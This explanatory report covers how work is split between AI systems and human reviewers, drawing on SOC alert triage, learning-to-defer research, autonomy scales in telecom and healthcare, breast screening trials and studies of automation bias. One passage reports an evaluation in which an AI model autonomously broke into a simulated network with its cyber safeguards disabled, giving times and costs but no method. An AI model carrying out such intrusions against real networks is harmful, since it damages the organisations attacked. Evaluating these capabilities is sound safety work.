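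If referring 5% of alerts reduces the cost of errors by 2 dollars per alert, averaged over all alerts, the SOC can pay up to 40 dollars per review and still break even. The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so the true break-even price is lower.

### What delay costs during an attack

The cost of review also depends on the damage done while the case waits. If an intruder does 100 dollars of damage an hour, waiting costs that much when the laptop is compromised and nothing when it is clean. With the costs in the table, a ten-minute wait lowers the threshold for automatic isolation from 46% to 44%, and a six-hour overnight wait lowers it to 18%. An alert that would go to a person at noon may therefore justify automatic isolation at midnight, because the wait for review is longer.

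Waiting before deciding can be a mistake even when an attack does little damage each hour. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), which simulated attacks on oilfield sensors, waiting six hours gave the lowest expected cost in 113 of 144 combinations of prices and attack rates, but only with the wait itself assumed to cost nothing. Deciding at once was better if each hour of an ongoing attack cost more than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of a missed attack. The 100 dollars an hour in the laptop example is within that range, at 0.5% of the cost of a missed intruder.

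AI is making attacks faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network on their own. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, nobody had planted a way in, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra.

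These times matter more for a SOC's overnight queue than for a ten-minute review. An attacker who needs five hours gains little while an analyst reads one alert, but could finish before the morning shift opens it. The test favoured the attacker in some ways, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). But many real networks are less well defended than the test network.

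Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and says that AI is helping attackers work faster, more persistently and at larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers are using known weaknesses, so the main change is that defenders have less time to respond. Responses are harder to automate than attacks, and one of the agency's senior officials warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

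### Learning to defer

The thresholds so far use one error rate for all reviewed cases, but people are better at some cases than others. If an AI is 70% confident about a blurred scan, passing it to a radiologist who gets 60% of such scans right doesn't help. But if an AI is 90% confident that a login is malicious, review by an analyst who knows that the employee is travelling might help a lot.

Learning to defer trains an AI to take this into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the field as the study of systems that either make a prediction or delegate the decision to a human expert, and traces it to work from 2018 and 2020. In the standard version, developers train two components together. One predicts the answer, and the other decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to the expert, based on the expert's accuracy and the cost of a review. The system should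 learn to keep cases where it is uncertain but the expert would do no better.

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to SOC alerts. In this system, four classifiers rate each alert on a scale from normal to critical. A second model then accepts the rating or sends the alert to an analyst, and adjusts its choices based on the analyst's corrections. The system also stores the analyst's ratings to reuse when a matching alert arrives.

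The simulation covered 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour, using two public datasets of network attacks. A single simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, enough for about ten critical alerts or 48 normal ones. The baseline was a fixed rule that sent an alert to the analyst unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed on its rating.

On one dataset, the classifiers alone rated 84.1% of critical alerts correctly. The fixed rule raised this to 86.4% and the adaptive system to 97.7%. As the adaptive system learned, its referrals fell from an average of 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500.

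In the other dataset, the analyst ran out of time, and the adaptive system processed only 63% of the critical alerts. It got all of those right. The rest kept the classifiers' original ratings, which were right about 62% of the time. Across all critical alerts, about 86% were rated correctly, compared with about 60% under the fixed rule.

Jalalvand and colleagues used the datasets' own labels as the simulated analyst's answers, so the analyst was always right. The study therefore shows that a system can learn where its classifiers are likely to be wrong, but not that it can learn where a person would do better. Real analysts make mistakes, and the system would store those mistakes and apply them to later alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having several analysts check a rating before the system stores it.

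Analysts' time is scarce in real SOCs as well. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Sending an alert to a person who never opens it adds delay without a review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses this by varying the penalty for deferring a case with how busy the experts are, so a case worth referring when they are free may not be worth referring when they have a long queue.

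That study also takes into account a second practical difficulty. The system receives feedback only on the cases it refers to a person, and only after someone has reviewed them. When it wrongly closes an alert itself, nobody corrects it, so it could remain confidently wrong about a whole category of alerts that it has stopped referring.

### How each sector writes the division down

Few organisations calculate a threshold for every decision. They more often use a scale of autonomy levels, which sets out what the AI may do and what a person must still do.

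Telecom has the most established scale of autonomy. TM Forum, an industry association, defines levels from 0, where people run the network by hand, to 5, where it is fully autonomous. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), the level depends on who handles five parts of a job: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At Level 4 the system handles the first four and shares goal-setting with people. At Level 5 it also sets its own goals.

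Operators receive Level 4 for selected scenarios, not whole networks. A scenario combines one type of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. In June 2026, the operator NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned Australia's first Level 4 validation, for keeping a single fixed wireless service running. Their system deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and automatically reverses it if necessary.

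This is a closed loop, in which automation detects a problem, chooses a fix and applies it without a person approving each action. Ericsson says it runs without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". How much that claim means depends on how often something non-standard happens and who deals with it. Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed human reviewers from exception handling.

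Some figures appear to conflict because some count individual scenarios and others rate whole networks. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Yet only 21% of respondents to its survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, and TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. An Accenture study gave much lower ratings, with 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. At least part of this disagreement probably comes from the scale itself, because TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level.

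Healthcare has proposals but no agreed standard. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, set out five levels:

- At A0, the AI provides information.
- At A1, it gives advice.
- At A2, it prepares an action, such as an order for a test, which a clinician must approve for that patient before it goes ahead.
- At A3, it acts within set limits without a clinician's approval of each case.
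- At A4, it manages care on its own and adapts as it goes.

They emphasise two boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the AI begins to prepare actions that a computer system can carry out. A doctor can then approve a finished order with a click instead of having to act on advice. The second is between A2 and A3, where the clinician no longer approves each case. An AI that draws a box on a chest scan is at A1. It would be at A2 if it also drafted the referral for a follow-up scan, and at A3 if it sent the referral itself.

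Liu and Liu assign a level to each task and action within a particular workflow, much as TM Forum assigns one to each scenario. One hospital AI could therefore be at A3 for booking follow-up scans and A1 for suggesting treatment. They say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and do not treat the top of the scale as the goal. Their article is a viewpoint illustrated with documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether two hospitals would give the same system the same level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* proposes a rival scale from L0 to L5. It also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical step, but places it at L3.

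Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for AI in SOCs, from manual to fully autonomous. Each level has a role for the analyst and a trust threshold that depends on the task. The right level depends on how complex the work is, how critical the affected business operation is and how much trust the decision requires. They demonstrate the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC, so it remains a research proposal.

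| | Networks | Healthcare | SOCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 5 | A0 to A4 | Five levels, manual to fully autonomous |
| What receives a level | One type of work in one part of the network | One task and action in one workflow | A SOC task, according to its complexity and risk |
| What a person still does near the top | Shares in setting goals and handles exceptions | At A3, sets the limits within which the AI acts | Varies with the task |
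| Standing in 2026 | Industry scale with formal validation | Competing proposals | Research proposals |

All three scales apply to jobs rather than products, which fits the decision rule because the harm from a mistake depends on the job. But a level only describes who acts, not how accurate the AI must be before it acts alone. Isolating a laptop and changing a core router could be at the same level, yet require 91.5% accuracy for the laptop and 99% for the router.

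Many organisations have not written down which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow, according to a summary by the security software company Elastic, *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026). If both figures are shares of all the SOCs surveyed, more than half of those using AI have no defined workflow for it. In such a SOC, each analyst decides which alerts to hand to the AI and how much of its work to check.

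### Breast screening as a tested division of labour

Breast screening offers the best evidence on the effects of changing who reviews which cases. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, although very few show cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that German screening still detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Radiologists are also in short supply, so the time they spend on reviews is a serious problem, as are the errors that remain.

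The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined whether a second one did too.

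*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was enough to indicate that detection had not fallen. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

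In the later analysis of detection, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to a little over one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This suggests the AI group benefited from earlier detection, not just more diagnoses of growths that would never have caused harm.

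The final analysis counted interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds, because a programme can find more cancers at screening without missing fewer. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference could have arisen by chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the new division of work was better than the old one or acceptably close to it, and the result met that standard. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

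A score below 10 does not rule out cancer, so the single radiologist who reads those mammograms still has cancers to find. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the rest. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

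*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women screened in routine practice at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The AI marked some images as normal, and issued an alert if a radiologist had judged an image normal that it had rated highly suspicious. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

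PRAIM was not a randomised trial. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the cases they read with it may have differed from those they read without it, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. PRAIM is still useful because it found a gain similar to MASAI's among 119 radiologists working as they normally would.

In other designs, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, for example, the AI acted as an independent third reader. If it gave a mammogram a high enough score, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the first two opinions, but it saves the radiologists no reading time.

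None of these studies let the AI clear a mammogram without a person reading it. They support using AI to decide how many people should look at a case, but provide no direct evidence about having nobody look at it.

### The dispute over keeping a reviewer

Researchers disagree about whether that last reviewer adds anything. Sceptics usually start with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and increase it when the person was.

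Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much better since then. If the pattern has held, there are now more tasks on which adding a person lowers accuracy. But in nearly all of the experiments, the person saw the AI's output and then decided every case. The results are evidence against that arrangement, and much weaker evidence about sending people only the cases they decide better than the AI does.

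More recent clinical research has found similar results. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 studies which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but a clinician and an AI together seldom do better than either alone. The effect varied with the clinician's expertise and how the two worked together.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues against the usual arrangement, in which AI only supports clinicians, who make every decision. Clinicians either form a first opinion before seeing the AI's output or see it from the start. Either way, a person must deal with every patient, even when the decision is routine.

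Some doctors argue for automation because patients would otherwise get no care at all. MedCity News (2026) describes a disease for which only about 15% of eligible people in the United States are screened. Staff have to order each test, interpret the result and arrange a referral, and patients drop out at every step. One doctor, Testa, argues that full automation could bring the rate close to 100%. Another, Mann, says that the workforce needed to deliver the recommended care doesn't exist. In the decision rule, $R$ includes the harm to everyone who never reaches a reviewer. That harm is a strong argument for automating the ordering of a safe test, but a weaker one for automating the interpretation, where a false positive may lead to an invasive procedure. Nobody has yet tested whether full automation would bring screening close to 100%.

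Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue for keeping clinicians in charge in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. AI systems learn from populations and work best on common presentations, but an individual patient may be unlike anyone in the training data. They estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would require between 50,000 and 150,000 specialised classifiers, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of that range.

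That estimate is a good argument against handing diagnosis as a whole to today's classifiers. It has little bearing on whether a hospital should automate one narrow task that an AI does well, and the scales in all three sectors divide the work by task. The estimate is also based on using a separate classifier for each variant of each disease, but a general-purpose model might cover many at once. Toma and Yusupov doubt that such models are reliable enough, but part of their evidence is a comparison of five models, including GPT-5, on a head scan, and newer models have since replaced those five.

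Their proposal for unusual patients is more useful to both sides. They suggest running a second algorithm to flag anyone who differs greatly from the patients the AI was trained on. This check could send a case to a clinician even when the AI reports high confidence, which would provide some protection where the AI's own estimate of $p$ is least reliable.

Toma and Yusupov also warn that automating the easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, makes them complacent and erodes their expertise. If they are right, the decision rule is flawed when used repeatedly. Suppose analysts who rarely handle a routine alert become less skilled, and the error rate after review rises from 1% to 3%. The threshold for isolating a laptop then falls from 91.5% to 89.5%, so an organisation following the rule would automate still more alerts, leaving the analysts with even less practice. An organisation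 that wants people who can take over when the AI fails may have to send them some cases that it would automate under the rule, and count the extra cost as training.

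## How wrong AI advice sways expert reviewers

The rule for dividing cases uses an error rate for reviewed cases, and reviewers' accuracy when they work alone does not predict that rate well. A radiologist who would have read a scan correctly alone may misread it after seeing the AI's answer. Most of the evidence for this comes from medical experiments in which researchers showed experts incorrect advice.

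Automation bias plausibly works in several steps. Suppose an AI labels a small shadow on a chest scan as harmless before the radiologist has formed an opinion. The label becomes an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. The radiologist reads ambiguous features as signs of a harmless shadow and looks less hard for signs of cancer. They may also feel that the AI shares responsibility for the answer, so checking the label seems less urgent.

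Researchers have measured the anchoring fairly directly. They have also measured how people search for evidence, with mixed results. The only evidence on shared responsibility from the experiments in this section is participants' remarks.

### An early estimate from mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) provides an early and much-cited estimate of how much wrong AI advice lowers accuracy. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

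The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the AI suggested it, but for only 20% when the AI suggested a wrong one. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. That group averaged more than 15 years' experience but had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The 46% therefore comes from 60 readings, 12 by each radiologist.

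The novices' 60-percentage-point gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, but did not compare either with the same radiologists working unaided. A novice who would score 60% alone, for instance, could gain 20 points from right suggestions and lose 40 from wrong ones.

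*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate could have biased the result in either direction. For example, it gave the radiologists more chances to notice errors and become wary, whereas in routine screening they might go weeks without seeing an error and check less.

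### Doctors trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six patients contained deliberate errors.

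Three doctors scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice each physician had received. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

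The 14-point difference probably understates how much reading an error lowers a doctor's score. The scores appear to cover all six patients, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the errors didn't affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

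The study used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, but that matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. A better model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but doctors might check it less.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between flawed and good advice, and we can't tell how flawed advice compares with no advice. A later trial with 72 trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested colour-coded warnings as a remedy.

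### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a plausible mistake in a textbook, or hears one from a colleague, may also reason worse, and that would not be automation bias. The trial compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so its results fit either explanation.

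To separate the two explanations, a study would have to give two groups of doctors identical advice, some right and some wrong, and tell one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. If the AI label itself matters, wrong advice should cause more errors in the group told it came from an AI. A third group with no advice would show how many errors the wrong advice adds under each label.

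In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already compared the two labels, but without the third group. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but with less training. Each doctor received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

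Radiologists diagnosed about 40 percentage points more of the X-rays correctly when the advice was right than when it was wrong. For the other doctors, the gap was about 38 points. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change either group's accuracy or the harm done by wrong advice. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its mistakes.

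This result supports the objection but does not settle it. The study could have missed a small difference between the labels, and doctors have become much more familiar with AI since 2021. The physicians in Qazi's study also read long, fluent answers from a language model, and putting a label on a short piece of advice can't reproduce that experience.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed every case in which the advice was wrong. Each doctor had only two such cases, so these figures don't show how many doctors always follow AI. About half of the radiologists' diagnoses were right when the advice was wrong, so if every radiologist had been equally likely to resist it, about a quarter would still have failed both cases by chance. The 28% is therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently more easily misled than others,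 and a hospital couldn't identify them from two cases.

If wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source, a hospital may achieve little by urging them to distrust AI in particular. Having doctors form an opinion before they see any advice might help more, and researchers have tried this with heart sounds. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually consult a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss the answer. An AI's advice, however, may already be on the screen when the doctor starts, and a fault in the system can mislead every doctor who uses it.

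### How strongly an AI's estimate pulls

The experiments above show that wrong advice lowers accuracy, but not how far it moves a particular judgement. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure this as the weight of advice:

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the AI and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its answer.

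In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

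In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. A shift like this can change a patient's care, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Below that level, the test can miss a mutation, and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

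A weight of 0.44 does not by itself show bias. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, someone with two independent and equally good estimates should give each about half the weight. The AI also helped on average, reducing the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit.

The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far as when it was better. This is better evidence of a problem. They could tell good estimates from bad ones to some degree, but not well enough to disregard the bad ones. Some of this movement is unavoidable for anyone who uses advice without knowing which advice is wrong.

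A ten-second countdown increased the weight reviewers gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues warn that a countdown differs from the time pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

Rosbach and colleagues' headline figure is a 7% rate of automation bias. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of the 25% line as the true value. Experts switched sides of this line to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates made with the AI, including the many where the AI was right. It is easy to misread as the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned.

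The share of right answers that experts gave up when the AI was wrong is one minus the relative self-reliance described earlier. Calculating it would mean dividing the 38 by the number of cases in which the expert was first right and the AI wrong. That number is well below 560, so the share must be higher than 7%.

Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% rate with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The similarity means little on its own, because these rates depend on how often the AI is wrong. An AI that never made a mistake would produce a rate of zero, even if its users never questioned it.

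Some of the 67 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is known to be inconsistent, and an expert who first said 24% could easily say 27% two weeks later. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

### Looking less for contrary evidence

A reviewer who searches less after seeing the AI's answer should miss more of what the AI missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed.

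The median reader detected 71% of those 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it, a drop from ten cancers to between five and six. This is a better measure of harm than Dratsch and colleagues' because the same people read the same images with and without the AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Reading alone, the median reader correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 39% when using the AI. The marks came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had already worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when reading alone, compared with two when using the AI.

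Readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall women would also find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. All ten readers worked alone first and then with the AI, so the study can't fully separate the AI's influence from a general change between the two sessions.

The eye-tracking results offer some support for the idea that readers search less when they use the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left tumours undetected.

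But the difference is about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, which seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone. They may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. That would be a failure of interpretation rather than search, and making readers look for longer might not correct it. A record of whether each reader's eyes landed on the tumour could distinguish the two explanations, which an average fixation rate can't do.

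Other eye-tracking studies conflict on whether AI narrows a reader's search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 breast radiologists. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the tumours and covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers also looked longer at the abnormalities when software drew boxes around them, but did not search a smaller area of the lungs. A narrower search is therefore not inevitable. When it does happen, it saves effort if the AI has marked the right place, but is dangerous if the AI has missed something elsewhere.

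If the AI marked more areas, it would miss fewer cancers, but readings would take longer. In Taib's study, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas.

### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers correct their trust in an AI once they see how patients fare. Its two online experiments involved 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants chose whether to treat each patient, and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

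In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others would get the drug.

Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups of patients, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. On average the doctors rated it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

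That mistake is partly excusable. A typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so chance alone could make the two recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it. A doctor who assumed that somebody had validated it would have had only modest reason to abandon its labels.

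The second experiment, with 118 doctors, is more troubling. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, but the correct rating was zero for both. They had plenty of evidence that the drug didn't work, since a typical doctor left about 19 patients in the second group untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

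In both experiments, the rating for patients labelled highly sensitive was close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This suggests the doctors judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and neglected how often untreated patients did. The AI's label made this worse by influencing whom they treated, and so what evidence they collected. In the first experiment, the typical doctor left only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, too few to learn much about recovery without the drug.

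The objection to Qazi's trial applies here too, because no group of doctors received the same labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, even though they did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. The common factor may be that people struggle to learn cause and effect once they have been given an expectation.

The experiments also left out the patient histories that doctors normally consult. They are still a useful warning, because the feedback was quicker and more complete than most radiologists or security analysts receive. In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this AI's reliability did not predict how often they treated patients, so asking them how much they trusted it would not have identified the doctors most at risk.

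### Whether responsibility feels shared

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. In effect, they left part of the search to the AI. They also said that having the AI's results encourages complacency.

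But two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify that opinion. These radiologists still felt responsible, and they expected more blame for wrongly rejecting the AI's advice than for needlessly following it.

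These comments come from a few people, and the experiment was not designed to test what they said. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA press release that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test that. Researchers could test it directly by telling a random half of reviewers that they must defend each decision to a colleague, then comparing how often each half follows wrong advice. Judging by the radiologists' remarks, people who fear blame may choose whichever answer is easiest to defend, so the test should also measure how often each half rejects right advice.

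### How much experience protects

Kim and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience, as Dratsch and colleagues had. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did the same in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, without images, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, a trainee saw either the right or the wrong estimate, chosen at random.

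| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: right category with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 81%, 25% | 82%, 46% |
| Kim and colleagues: AI's false alarms rated clearly normal without AI, then with it | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: right next step with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77%, 45% | No such group | 91%, 89% |

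Experience helped in all three studies. Experienced reviewers may know the right answer more often, or they may be more likely to keep it when the AI disagrees. Kim's results suggest the second explanation. Without the AI, residents recognised the harmless features as often as the most experienced radiologists did, but the AI's marks then changed the residents' minds and not the experienced radiologists'. However, each percentage in that row comes from only 30 ratings, made by three people on ten false alarms.

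The advanced trainees in the breast study also had less confidence in wrong estimates than the early trainees did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the early trainees' median only fell from 4 to 3. The consequences were most serious when the patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. Early trainees then chose the right next step in 12 of 25 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right.

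The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so an advanced trainee had a good chance of noticing. Subtler errors might have misled both groups. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. They had to choose between categories on a scale, where a wrong suggestion can be more plausible.

Experience may also protect reviewers less when an AI misses something than when it marks something wrongly. Kim's specialists could inspect a marked artery and see that it was normal. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked many of the cancers the AI had left unmarked. These are small studies of different diseases, but the pattern matches the phishing trial at Microsoft, where a false all-clear did much more damage than a false alarm.

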